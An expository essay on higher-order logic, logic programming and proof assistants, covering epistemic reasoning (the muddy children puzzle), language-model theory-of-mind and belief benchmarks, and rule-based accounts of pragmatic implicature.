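EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, where n is the size of the input and p is some polynomial. The bound for 2-EXP is 2^(2^p(n)), and the bound for k-EXP stacks k exponentials. NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P, and co-NEXP is to NEXP as co-NP is to NP.

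Each order adds an exponential because it lets a program count further. To simulate a long computation, a program has to number the steps. With three stations in a line, it can count from 0 to 2. A set of stations can represent a binary number, with one digit for each station, so the program can use these sets to count from 0 to 7. A set of these sets represents a number with eight binary digits, so the program can count from 0 to 255. If the largest number at one level is N, the largest at the next is 2^(N+1) − 1. Charalambidis and colleagues also prove the converse, that evaluating a program of a given order never takes longer than its class allows.

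Under well-founded semantics, each added order therefore lets programs express problems that no lower-order program can. It also raises the worst-case time bound, because the old bound becomes an exponent in the new one. For an input of size 10, this can take the bound from 2¹⁰, or 1,024 steps, to 2 to the power of 2¹⁰, a number with 309 digits. Only the hardest programs come near such bounds. For example, `subset` is second-order, but testing it for two listed relations takes little time.

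Logic programs under well-founded semantics are at least as powerful as programs one order lower under stable models. A translator with an answer set solver can therefore handle the tour without relation variables by guessing the ordering as a set of facts, as the program for the critics guessed a group. The advantage of the higher-order version is that its definitions of `ordering` and `subset` apply to any relation. But Charalambidis and colleagues leave an implementation to future work and expect it to be challenging, so for now their results indicate what such a solver could do.

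### Solving for a function

λProlog, which Dale Miller and Gopalan Nadathur introduced in 1986, does run on real computers. Charalambidis and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that people have used it for theorem proving and program analysis, although it never became mainstream. Its variables can stand for functions and predicates, and its engine tries to work out their values by higher-order unification.

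Consider the sentence "Ann admires her boss, and so does Ben", where "her" refers to Ann. To find out what Ben does, we need a predicate P for which P(ann) means that Ann admires Ann's boss:

P(ann) = admires(ann, boss(ann))

The equation has four solutions. The notation λx. means that x is the argument.

| Value of P | What P(ben) means |
|---|---|
| λx. admires(x, boss(x)) | Ben admires his own boss |
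| λx. admires(x, boss(ann)) | Ben admires Ann's boss |
| λx. admires(ann, boss(x)) | Ann admires Ben's boss |
| λx. admires(ann, boss(ann)) | Ann admires her own boss |

Only the top two are possible readings of the English. Mary Dalrymple, Stuart Shieber and Fernando Pereira, who proposed this analysis in 1991, added a restriction that excludes the others.

First-order unification, as in Prolog, always ends, and if there is a solution, it finds a single most general one. Higher-order unification may find several, or infinitely many, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a solution exists. Gérard Huet and Claudio Lucchesi independently proved this for third-order problems in the early 1970s, and Warren Goldfarb proved it for second-order problems in 1981.

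In 1991, Miller identified a large class of manageable cases, now called patterns. In a pattern, every unknown function takes only distinct bound variables as arguments. Bound variables are placeholders, such as the x in λx. Suppose P(x) = admires(x, boss(x)) must hold for every x. Because x has no meaning outside the equation, both occurrences on the right must come from P's argument, so P can only be λx. admires(x, boss(x)). Unification of patterns always ends and, like Prolog's, gives a single most general solution if one exists. The sentence about Ann and Ben falls outside the class because Ann is a particular person, so each mention of her could come from P's argument or be a fixed part of P.

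### Which properties does "every property" include?

Under standard semantics, X in the induction axiom ranges over every property of numbers, including those that no formula defines. This makes the axiom strong enough to fix the natural numbers exactly, but it also means that no proof system can be complete.

Second-order logic has no complete proof system. A few second-order axioms, including induction, entail every true sentence about adding and multiplying natural numbers. If a complete proof system existed, a computer could use it to list all these truths one after another, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Some entailed conclusions therefore can't be proved however long a search runs, unlike in first-order logic.

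In 1950, Leon Henkin restored completeness by changing what the variables range over. Each Henkin model has its own collection of properties and relations, and "for all X" covers only those. The collection must include every property and relation that a formula defines, and it must satisfy axioms of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sentence then follows from the axioms exactly when it is true in all Henkin models. In effect, properties become another sort of individual, and the logic behaves like first-order logic with several kinds of variables.

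Henkin semantics loses some of the expressive power that was the reason for using second-order logic. Some Henkin models of the longer line contain the critics without numbers but not the group of them in the collection, because no formula defines that group. The Geach-Kaplan formula is false in such a model, although the critics who would make it true are there.

The weaker semantics is safe for checking because every standard model is also a Henkin model, so anything proved from Henkin's axioms is true under standard semantics. A failed search for a proof is harder to interpret, because a conclusion may be true in all the standard models of the premises but false in some other Henkin model.

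### Checking is easier than finding

Finding a higher-order proof may require inventing a property for an induction or solving a higher-order unification problem, which no algorithm can do in all cases. A finished proof can state the property, or the function that solves the unification problem, so a proof checker only has to substitute it into the formula and compare the result with the one written in the proof.

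Isabelle/HOL and Lean are proof assistants, in which people write formal proofs with the help of automatic tools. Both use higher-order languages and check every proof step with a small program called the kernel. The tools that search for proofs can be large, fast and buggy, because the kernel will reject a wrong proof. For example, Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool passes a problem to automatic provers such as Vampire and CVC4 and uses what they find to construct a proof that Isabelle then checks.

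However, the kernel guarantees only that a theorem follows from the axioms. Isabelle lets users declare any formula as an axiom, and if the axioms are contradictory, every statement has a proof that the kernel will accept.

### Explanations as Isabelle theories

In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) used Isabelle/HOL to check explanations written in ordinary English. Each problem has a premise, a hypothesis that should follow from it, and an explanation that connects the two. They took 100 problems each from e-SNLI, QASC and WorldTree. The e-SNLI sentences are about everyday scenes, while the other two collections contain school science questions whose explanations combine several facts.

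A language model first parses each sentence and then translates it into a formula about events. In this style, "A girl and a boy painted a fence" becomes

∃e ∃x ∃y ∃z ( painted(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ girl(x) ∧ agent(e, y) ∧ boy(y) ∧ patient(e, z) ∧ fence(z) )

where e is the event of painting, its agents do the painting, and its patient is the thing they paint. The explanation supplies the axioms, the premise supplies the assumptions, and the hypothesis is the goal. The language model also compares the quantifiers with what it knows about the world, to catch axioms such as "all animals are mammals". To test for contradictions, the system replaces the goal with "False" and tries to prove that. If it succeeds, the axioms contradict each other or the assumptions, and the model has to revise them. If it fails, a contradiction may still be there, because the search may have missed it.

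Sledgehammer then looks for a proof of the real goal. If it finds none, the language model drafts a proof in steps, Isabelle identifies the step that fails, and the model rewrites the explanation to supply what is missing. This repeats for up to ten rounds. Each cell gives the share of explanations that had a proof before and after rewriting.

| Model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
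| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |
| GPT-4o | 39% → 89% | 10% → 79% | 9% → 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% → 78% | 11% → 68% | 6% → 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32% → 77% | 12% → 71% | 5% → 47% |

The rise from 41% to 95% starts from the new system's own initial score, although the paper's introduction presents it as a gain over Explanation-Refiner, an older system described in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024). The older system, also using DeepSeek-V3, ended at 69% on e-SNLI, 38% on QASC and 31% on WorldTree. The improvement over it is still large, especially on the science questions, and the new system needed about a third as many calls to the language model on e-SNLI. All four models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

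These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the system rewrites an explanation until the hypothesis follows from it. A proof shows that the final version is sufficient for the hypothesis, but that version may be false, and the original may have been unsound. Even a false hypothesis could be proved if the model added a false axiom that the quantifier check missed.

A proof can also succeed without using the premise, as one of the paper's examples shows. The premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the hypothesis is that there are people outside. The explanation, "A man and woman are at the park", becomes an axiom that *some* man and *some* woman are at a park, with nothing to identify them as the couple on the bench. The proof fails at first because the axioms don't include the facts that men and women are people and that parks are outdoors. If the model adds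 those two facts, the axioms alone prove that somebody is outside. The test for contradictions would not catch this, because the axioms are consistent.

The paper's printed examples also don't use the higher-order part of Isabelle's language. Their variables stand for people, things and events, so a first-order prover could accept the same formulas. The results are evidence that language models can write for a proof assistant and use its feedback, but not evidence of how well they translate sentences like the one about the critics.

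*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) separates translation from proof. Its prompts ask a language model to write e-SNLI problems as Isabelle theories, but the model must write `sorry` instead of a proof. This command makes Isabelle accept a statement unproved, so the theory only has to compile. Compiling catches missing brackets and predicates applied to arguments of the wrong type, but a theory can compile even if its hypothesis doesn't follow from its axioms.

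The prompts also require the model to write the premise with the same predicates as the explanation's rule, so that the rule applies directly and yields the hypothesis. This requirement guards against mismatched names such as `Dog` and `CuteDog`, which caused many of the failures with first-order provers. But it also gives the model the conclusion in advance and asks for premises that lead to it. If the English premise doesn't quite support the hypothesis, a model that follows the instruction may add the missing support in its translation, and the kernel cannot detect this.

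## Can a logic program reason about what people believe?

The verb "admires" relates one person to another, whereas "believes" relates a person to a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the example "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown" and treats such sentences as relating a person to a proposition, which is what a statement expresses. "Knows" and "wants" also take statements, since a person who wants to win wants it to be true that she wins. "And" and "not" take statements too, but a solver can work out whether "P and Q" is true from whether P is true and whether Q is, while it can't work out whether anybody believes P just from whether P is true.

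In first-order logic, a formula can't be the argument of a predicate, but a term that names the formula can. A Prolog program about Lois Lane, the reporter in the Superman stories, can therefore contain this fact:

```
believes(lois, can_fly(superman)).
```

Here `can_fly` is a function symbol that shares its spelling with a predicate, as the name `reports_to` shared its spelling with a relation. The fact doesn't commit the program to Superman's being able to fly. A rule can connect the belief to the facts where a programmer needs it:

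```
mistaken(X, P) :- believes(X, P), \+ call(P).
```

This makes Lois mistaken if the program cannot derive that Superman can fly. But Prolog does not derive new beliefs from the ones she has unless someone adds a rule for combining them. If she also believes that anyone who can fly can cross the river, Prolog will not derive that she believes Superman can cross it without such a rule.

### Two names for one man

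Lois works with Clark Kent and doesn't know that he is Superman. First-order logic with equality has a rule that if two names stand for the same thing, either can replace the other anywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* sets out the trouble this causes:

- superman = clark
- believes(lois, can_fly(superman))
- Therefore, believes(lois, can_fly(clark))

Gottlob Frege raised the puzzle in 1892. *Propositional attitude statements* (Taylor, 1998) describes a widely accepted response, that "Lois believes that … can fly" is not simply a long predicate true or false of the man himself. Philosophers disagree about what it is instead. Nathan Salmon accepted the puzzle's conclusion, arguing in the 1980s that Lois does believe Clark can fly and that saying so is merely misleading.

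Prolog doesn't take the step to Clark, but only because `superman` and `clark` are different names and so never unify. For the same reason, it can't derive that Clark can fly, which does follow. A programmer can restore that inference with the fact `same(clark, superman)` and this rule:

```
can_fly(X) :- same(X, Y), can_fly(Y).
```

The programmer needs a similar rule for every ordinary predicate and must leave it out for `believes`. The program then gives the usual answers about Lois, but it does so because the programmer already knew which inferences to block.

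### Worlds that a person cannot rule out

Another approach replaces the statement inside "knows" with a claim about possible worlds, each of which settles every relevant fact. Let R(a, w, v) mean that in world w, person a cannot rule out world v. "In w, a knows P" then becomes:

∀v (R(a, w, v) → P(v))

*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same clause for "believes". Whatever a knows is true, because w itself must be among the worlds she cannot rule out. This requirement does not apply to belief, so she can believe something false.

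P is now an ordinary predicate of worlds, which makes the formula first-order. Nesting is easy too. For "Ann knows that Ben knows P", the translator replaces P(v) with the formula for what Ben knows in v. Even "Ann knows everything that Ben knows", which quantifies over statements, has a first-order version:

∀v (R(ann, w, v) → R(ben, w, v))

This means that Ann has ruled out every world that Ben has.

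Worlds alone don't solve the problem of Clark Kent. If `superman` stands for the same man in every world, the replacement goes through as before. The translator has to let names vary, so that superman(v) is whoever goes by that name in v:

∀v (R(lois, w, v) → can_fly(superman(v), v))

In the actual world w, superman(w) = clark(w). That equation doesn't imply that superman(v) = clark(v) in every world v consistent with Lois's beliefs, so the program can't conclude from what she believes about Superman that she believes the same about Clark.

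The approach also greatly overstates what people know. If P entails Q, then Q is true in every world where P is true, so anyone who knows P also knows Q. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. The Prolog encoding had the opposite fault, because Lois believed only what somebody had typed in.

### What everybody knows that everybody knows

A statement is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. P is common knowledge in world w exactly when it is true in every world reachable from w in one or more steps, where each step leads to a world that somebody cannot rule out. This is the railway problem with worlds in place of stations. Each level of knowledge has its own first-order formula, but compactness rules out a single first-order formula for all of them, as it did for `route`.

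When the worlds form a finite list, the two rules for `route` do the job, with a link from one world to another whenever somebody in the first cannot rule out the second. The underscore stands for any person:

```
link(W, V) :- possible(_, W, V).

not_common(P, W) :- statement(P), route(W, V), not holds(P, V).
```

P is common knowledge in W if the solver cannot derive `not_common(P, W)`.

The muddy children puzzle shows why the endless levels matter. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) works through a version with Alice, Bob and Carol, who can see one another's foreheads but not their own. Alice and Bob are muddy. Their father announces that at least one of the three is muddy, then repeatedly asks which of them know whether they are muddy themselves. In the table, MMC is the world in which Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean.

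| What happens | Worlds left |
|---|---|
| The children look at one another | MMM, MMC, MCM, CMM, MCC, CMC, CCM, CCC |
| The father makes his announcement | MMM, MMC, MCM, CMM, MCC, CMC, CCM |
| He asks, and nobody knows | MMM, MMC, MCM, CMM |
| He asks again, and only Alice and Bob know | MMC |

In MCC, Alice would see two clean faces and know that she was muddy. Her silence therefore eliminates MCC, and the other children's silence eliminates CMC and CCM. Alice sees that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean, so at first she couldn't tell MMC from CMC. With CMC eliminated, she knows that she is muddy, and Bob reasons in the same way. Carol sees two muddy faces and still can't tell MMM from MMC. Once Alice and Bob answer, she knows that she is clean, because in MMM they would also see two muddy faces and be as unsure as she was.

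All three children could see mud before their father spoke. But Alice could not rule out CMC, in which only Bob is muddy and sees only clean faces, so she didn't know whether Bob knew that anyone was muddy. The father's announcement made it common knowledge that someone was. Without the announcement, the children would learn nothing when no one stepped forward, because *Muddy Waters* (van Ditmarsch, 2025) notes that it is common knowledge at the outset that no child knows whether it is muddy. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026) gives the general result by induction that if k children are muddy, all k step forward in round k.

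An answer set program can carry out the elimination:

```
unsure(C, W, T) :- live(W, T), live(V, T), same_view(C, W, V), V != W.

ruled_out(V, T) :- live(V, T), actual(W), unsure(C, W, T), not unsure(C, V, T).
ruled_out(V, T) :- unsure(C, V, T), actual(W), not unsure(C, W, T).

live(V, T+1) :- live(V, T), not ruled_out(V, T), T < 3.
```

Other facts list the seven worlds that are live in round 1, the actual world, and which worlds look alike to which child. A child is unsure when another live world looks the same to her. A world drops out if the children would have answered differently in it. Each round depends only on the one before, so the program has a single stable model.

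### Proving things about knowledge itself

Higher-order logic can contain the whole translation as a definition. A statement becomes a property of worlds, and "knows" becomes a function from one such property to another:

knows(a, P) = λw. ∀v (R(a, w, v) → P(v))

"Ann knows that Ben knows P" then becomes knows(ann, knows(ben, P)), which a prover can unfold automatically. *Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory* (Benzmüller and Paulson, 2009) proved an embedding of this kind sound and complete for a broad family of modal logics, the logics of "knows", "believes" and "necessarily", so one general prover can handle all of them. *Automating Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory* (Benzmüller, 2009) tried this with off-the-shelf higher-order provers and with model generators, which look for counterexamples.

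Such a prover can also check claims about the logic. One example is that whatever Ann knows is true, for every statement P, exactly when she can never rule out the world she is in:

∀P ∀w (knows(ann, P)(w) → P(w)) ↔ ∀w R(ann, w, w)

The right-to-left direction is immediate. For the other direction, let P be the property of being a world that Ann cannot rule out from w. In w, she knows P, because P is true of every world she cannot rule out. By the left-hand side, P is then true of w itself, so she cannot rule out w. The first-order translation cannot express the equivalence, because it quantifies over P. Henkin's weaker semantics is enough for the proof, because P is defined by a formula. Higher-order logic can also define common knowledge, by quantifying over relations.

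### "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?"

Language models can fail at the much simpler task of registering that a person holds a belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the KaBLE benchmark to test this. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, reports results for 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o confirmed that users held the beliefs they stated in 98.2% of cases when the belief was true, but in only 64.4% when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, the rate fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

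Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for the cause by testing ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They asked questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". The models did 28 points better when X was true than when it was false for "believe", and 50 points better for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt", they did 14 points better when X was false.

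The models often answered whether X is true instead of the question they were asked. They checked the facts in about 43% of the reasoning that Nguyen and Salim sampled. When X was false, their answers were right 25% of the time after such a check and 76% of the time without one. For four verbs, including "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, while telling them to check lowered it to 37%.

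Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the ability but misread the task. The size of the change supports this conclusion. However, the right answer to every question was "yes", so the instruction may also have made the models more inclined to agree. Nguyen and Salim did not test any closed frontier models.

A Prolog program that contains `believes(user, P)` cannot make this mistake, because looking up the fact doesn't run P. But this helps only if the language model writes the fact, and it may leave the fact out when it is correcting the user.

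"Thinks" can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that the belief is false. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open-weight models, found that both people and models are more inclined to attribute a false belief after "John thinks…" than after a description of where John looks. The formula for "thinks" leaves open whether P is true.

### Is the calculation hard, or deciding who knows what?

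Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, isolated the calculation by giving models muddy-children puzzles with ten people. In half the puzzles, everyone saw everyone else. In the rest, each person saw a random selection of the others, and the prompt specified who saw whom. Some puzzles used classic stories, and others used new ones about gymnasts or health checks. Each score below is the average of how well a model identified the "yes" cases and the "no" cases, where 1 is perfect.

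| Model | Full views, classic / new story | Partial views, classic / new story |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.28 / 0.08 |

Gabay and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the models' reliance on familiar patterns. With full views, a short formula gives the round in which the muddy children know they are muddy: the number of muddy children, minus the number announced, plus one. With partial views no such formula exists, and the solver has to eliminate possible worlds. Every puzzle with partial views was less familiar and took more work, so the test can't separate the two effects. A program can do this work easily, because the announcement in these puzzles, that at least eight of the ten people had the feature, leaves only 56 worlds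 to start with.

Five other models scored too low on the classic puzzle to be included in the main comparison. One was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 46%. That score probably reflects the prompt, which required the answer before any explanation, more than the model's ability.

Stories about hidden objects test belief in another way. If Alice puts a ball in a box and leaves, and Bob then moves it to a drawer, Alice will still look in the box. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes an early hybrid from 2023, SymbolicToM, which read such stories sentence by sentence and kept a graph of who believed what. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system, RecToM, in which a language model turns each sentence into facts and judges which events each character observed. Fixed rules apply most of the updates, and a character who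 misses an event keeps the old belief. To find where Elizabeth thinks Jacob thinks the ball is, the system builds Elizabeth's version of the story, builds Jacob's version from hers, and looks up the ball's location in the last state.

RecToM scored 100% with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with beliefs nested up to four deep. Hi-ToM provides rules about who observes what. A character in a room sees what happens there, everybody notices who enters and leaves, and only the two people involved hear a private remark. The score shows that the calculation is manageable given such rules.

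RecToM also gives each character exactly one version of events and makes the closed-world assumption about it. Characters can therefore be wrong but not undecided, so RecToM cannot represent Carol, who can't tell MMM from MMC, or anyone else in the muddy children puzzle.

Wu and colleagues use epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, only in training. A simulator labelled the steps in 20,000 generated stories as right or wrong, and a language model learned from these labels to score reasoning. At test time, a small model writes up to 1,024 lines of reasoning per question, and the scores determine which answer is chosen. This method raised Llama 3.2 3B from 47% to 81% on Hi-ToM. The result may overstate how well the method works, because the test stories came from the same kind of generator as the training stories. No solver checks the final answer, so the logic does not guarantee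 that it is correct.

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to measure each source of difficulty. Their system, PDDL-Mind, has a language model rewrite a story as a sequence of actions in a planning language that gives each action conditions and effects. A program executes the actions and records what each character has seen and heard. The language model then answers the question from that record. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on two benchmarks about people's beliefs and goals.

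| Setup | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| Story rewritten as actions, not executed | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Actions executed by the program | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| Humans | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test parsing and keeping track of events. Rewriting the story before any program ran produced the larger gain. People had designed the vocabulary for that rewriting, which included seven actions and rules for what counts as seeing and hearing. When the model had to invent its own vocabulary, accuracy fell to 74.9% and 78.9%, even though a program still executed the result.

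They also examined 40 of the full system's errors. In 13, the record of events was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, the model had classified a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of a container, so the program rejected the action of opening it. The model then answered from a record in which nobody had looked into any cabinet. In the other 27, the record was right and the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one, a character called Karen opened a microwave, saw some chips and left them there, and the model inferred that she was looking for chips. The program has no rule connecting what people leave behind with what they want. Someone could add a rule that people don't want what they pass over, but it would be defeasible, since Karen might be coming back for the chips later.

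So language models do fail at the calculation, and a program can do it instead. How well a system decides who knows what is harder to assess, because the benchmarks settle most of it by convention. In FanToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, everyone present hears everything. PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o scored 80% on this benchmark, compared with 87.5% for humans. The minutes of a real meeting may list Carol as present, but a translator who writes `heard(carol, new_deadline)` on that basis is guessing that she was listening.

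## Can pragmatic inference be written as rules?

Listeners regularly draw conclusions that go beyond a speaker's words, and speakers count on this. If a teacher says "Some students passed", her colleagues will usually conclude that not all did, although the sentence doesn't entail this. If this inference followed a rule, a solver could make it.

Paul Grice, who coined the term "implicature", thought that a listener could always back up a pragmatic inference with an argument. According to his *Logic and Conversation* (1975), people in conversation normally cooperate. They give as much information as the occasion requires, say only what they have reason to believe, stay relevant, and express themselves clearly. Suppose a man planning a trip through France asks a woman where a friend lives, and she answers, "Somewhere in the South of France". Her answer tells him less than he needs. If she is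 cooperating, she must be avoiding a claim she has no evidence for, so he concludes that she doesn't know the town.

Later linguists, among them Laurence Horn and Gerald Gazdar, explained words like "some" in the same way. The colleagues' argument about the teacher runs roughly as follows:

1. The teacher said only that some students passed.
2. "All students passed" would have been just as short, relevant and more informative.
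3. If she knew that all had passed, she would therefore have said so.
4. So she does not know that all passed.
5. She has seen the results, so she knows whether all passed.
6. So she knows that not all passed, which means that not all did.

Lines 4 and 6 follow by classical logic. The uncertainty is in the premises about the teacher. If she has marked only half the papers, line 5 is false and the argument stops at line 4. Van Rooij and Schulz, in *Non-monotonic reasoning in interpretation*, formalize both stages using the possible-worlds treatment of "knows". They first assume that the speaker knows nothing relevant beyond what she has said, and then that she is as well informed about the question as the first assumption allows.

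### A conclusion the speaker can take back

The teacher may go on, "In fact, all of them did." Her colleagues then drop their conclusion that not all the students passed, and nobody accuses her of contradicting herself. An entailed conclusion can't be dropped this way. A further premise can rule out situations in which the earlier premises are true but can't add any, so whatever followed before still follows. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If "some passed" entailed "not all passed", the teacher's two sentences together would entail both that all passed and that not all did.

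Defeasible inference therefore needs a non-monotonic logic, in which a new premise can remove a conclusion. Answer set programming is one, because of its `not`. This program treats "not all" as a default:

```
some_passed :- said(some).
all_passed  :- said(all).
unsure      :- said(possibly_all).

-all_passed :- said(some), not all_passed, not unsure.

said(some).
```

The minus sign is strong negation, so the last rule means that if the teacher said "some", then not all passed, unless the program can derive that all did or that she left the matter open. To run the program, the solver tests the guess that some passed and not all did. The guess contains neither `all_passed` nor `unsure`, so both "not" conditions hold and the rule yields `-all_passed`, as guessed. If somebody adds the fact `said(all)`, the program derives `all_passed`, which blocks the default. Each version has a single stable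 model:

| What the teacher says | Did all students pass? |
|---|---|
| "Some students passed." | No |
| "Some students passed. In fact, all of them did." | Yes |
| "Some students passed, possibly all." | Unknown |

Without its two "not" conditions, the rule would make the middle case contradictory.

The program gives the right answers, but it doesn't distinguish between a speaker correcting herself and other evidence showing that what she implied was false. Suppose the teacher says only "Some students passed", and the school register then shows that everyone did. A programmer would enter `all_passed` as a fact, and this would override the default just as it does when she corrects herself. Her colleagues would see a difference, because in the register case she had misled them.

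The same design covers the customers' conclusion, from the shop's 30-day rule, that an item returned on day 31 is late. Logic textbooks list this inference as a fallacy. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) turns it into a default: given "if P, then Q" and "not P", conclude "not Q" unless something shows otherwise. For the shop, this becomes:

```
on_time(X)  :- within_30(X).
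-on_time(X) :- -within_30(X), not on_time(X).
```

If the shop later announces that Christmas gifts can be returned until the end of January, one more rule for `on_time` overrides the default for those items. Unlike in the refund program, the inference now has its own line.

Default rules are harder to write when the program has to represent "some students" as individuals. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) represents "Some students pass" by introducing two students, one who passes and one who by default does not. If the speaker adds that all students pass, a new rule overrides the default and the second student passes too. But the second student stays in the program, even though the only reason to introduce one was the implicature that not all students pass, which has been withdrawn.

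A default also applies too often if its only trigger is the word "some". Van Rooij and Schulz discuss an example from Stephen Levinson in which an investigator asks, "Is there any evidence against them?" and hears, "Some of their identity documents are forgeries." Nobody concludes that the other documents are genuine, because one forgery is enough to answer the question. Levinson proposed that listeners draw the conclusion automatically and then withdraw it as irrelevant. If so, people should read more slowly in such contexts, but several experiments found no slowdown. Van Rooij and Schulz note that supporters of a rival theory ran many of the experiments, but still find it natural to conclude that context decides whether the inference arises. The program would then need another condition in its last rule, such as `at_issue(how_many)`, and somebody would have to judge when that condition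 holds.

### Denying the alternatives

A default rule for "some" does nothing for "or", so a programmer would need one rule after another. A more general method derives the implicature from what the speaker could have said instead. De Vries, in *Quantity Implicatures in Extended Logic Programming*, does this by applying the closed-world assumption only to the predicate in the question. Adapted to the exam, with the question "Who passed?" and the answer "Ann or Ben passed", his program is:

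```
student(ann).  student(ben).  student(cara).

-passed(S) :- student(S), not passed(S).

passed(ann) :- -passed(ben).
passed(ben) :- -passed(ann).
```

The program has two stable models, one in which only Ann passed and one in which only Ben did. Cara did not pass in either model, and Ann and Ben did not both pass. The program thus yields the implicatures "nobody else" and "not both", although no rule encodes either.

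Well-founded semantics gives "nobody else" but leaves Ann and Ben unknown, so it does not derive "not both". De Vries points out that the well-founded model is quick to compute, whereas finding all the relevant models can take far longer. He takes this to support the view that people work out "not both" only when the context calls for it. This is weak evidence about people, because the extra time is a worst case for large programs and a listener here has only two names to consider.

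The method also concludes too much. If five students took the exam and the answer is "Some students passed", then exactly one student passes in each stable model, and the solver reports that exactly one did. The problem doesn't show in De Vries's example because with only two boys, "exactly one boy is coming" and "not all boys are coming" are equivalent.

Danny Fox's exhaustification account of 2007 instead starts from an explicit list of alternatives. Linglib's *Fox 2007*, from a code library of linguistic theories, describes a silent operator in the grammar that works much like "only". The operator conjoins a sentence with the negation of every *innocently excludable* alternative. To find these, we look for sets of alternatives that can all be false while the sentence is true, and keep the sets that we can't enlarge. An alternative is innocently excludable if it belongs to every set we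 have kept. For "Ann or Ben passed", the alternatives are "Ann passed", "Ben passed" and "Ann and Ben passed":

| Alternatives denied together | Can "Ann or Ben passed" still be true? |
|---|---|
| "Ann passed", "Ann and Ben passed" | Yes, if only Ben passed |
| "Ben passed", "Ann and Ben passed" | Yes, if only Ann passed |
| "Ann passed", "Ben passed" | No |
| All three | No |

The top two rows are the sets that we can't enlarge, and only "Ann and Ben passed" belongs to both. Denying "Ann passed" as well would be arbitrary, since nothing favors it over "Ben passed". With A for "Ann passed" and B for "Ben passed", the strengthened sentence is

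(A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B).

The full definition quantifies over propositions and sets of propositions, so it belongs to higher-order logic. But once someone has listed the alternatives, a program only has to check their subsets. Three alternatives have eight subsets, and ten have 1,024. For simple sentences like these, the program can test each subset by trying every combination of true and false.

With "all students passed" as the only alternative to "some students passed", the operator adds "not all" and avoids the unwanted "exactly one". The difference from de Vries's result comes from the alternatives, since his program in effect keeps the situations in which as few students as possible passed. Spector (2016), in *Comparing exhaustivity operators*, proves that minimizing and innocent exclusion always agree if the list of alternatives contains the conjunction of any alternatives on it. If the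 list for "Ann or Ben passed" has only "Ann passed" and "Ben passed", minimizing gives "not both", but innocent exclusion adds nothing. With "Ann and Ben passed" also on the list, innocent exclusion gives "not both" too.

Permission shows why a translator might want such an operator. When a shop offers "a refund or a replacement", a customer concludes that she may choose either. The formula "she may have a refund, or she may have a replacement" would be true even if the shop allowed only replacements. In *Free choice, simplification, and Innocent Inclusion*, Bar-Lev and Fox (2020) follow the denials with a step that affirms alternatives. This step finds the largest sets of alternatives that can all be true together with the original sentence and the denials, then affirms the alternatives that belong to every such set. "You may have a refund" and "You may have a replacement" can both be true,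 so the step adds both. For "Ann or Ben passed" it adds nothing, because "not both" already prevents "Ann passed" and "Ben passed" from being true together.

On this account, "Ann or Ben passed" has one reading with the silent operator and one without it. The reading with the operator entails "not both", and a speaker who adds "in fact, both did" shows that she meant the other one. A translator therefore has to choose between two formulas, much as with any ambiguous sentence.

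A hybrid system has to decide which implicatures a sentence has before it discards the wording. "Ann or Ben passed" suggests "not both", while "Ann or Ben passed, or both did" does not, yet their formulas are equivalent in classical logic. A method that uses only this logical meaning must therefore give both sentences the same implicatures, which Van Rooij and Schulz call the functionality problem. A solver that receives only the finished formula cannot determine which sentence the speaker used.

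### The cheapest explanation

Many implicatures don't depend on a particular word. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver concludes that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage is or may be open and has petrol to sell.

Jerry Hobbs and colleagues proposed in *Interpretation as Abduction* (1993) that interpreting a text means finding the best explanation of why it would be true. Abduction is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In their method, the listener tries to prove the content of the sentence from what he already knows and may assume whatever he can't prove. Each assumption adds a penalty, and the proof with the lowest total penalty gives the interpretation.

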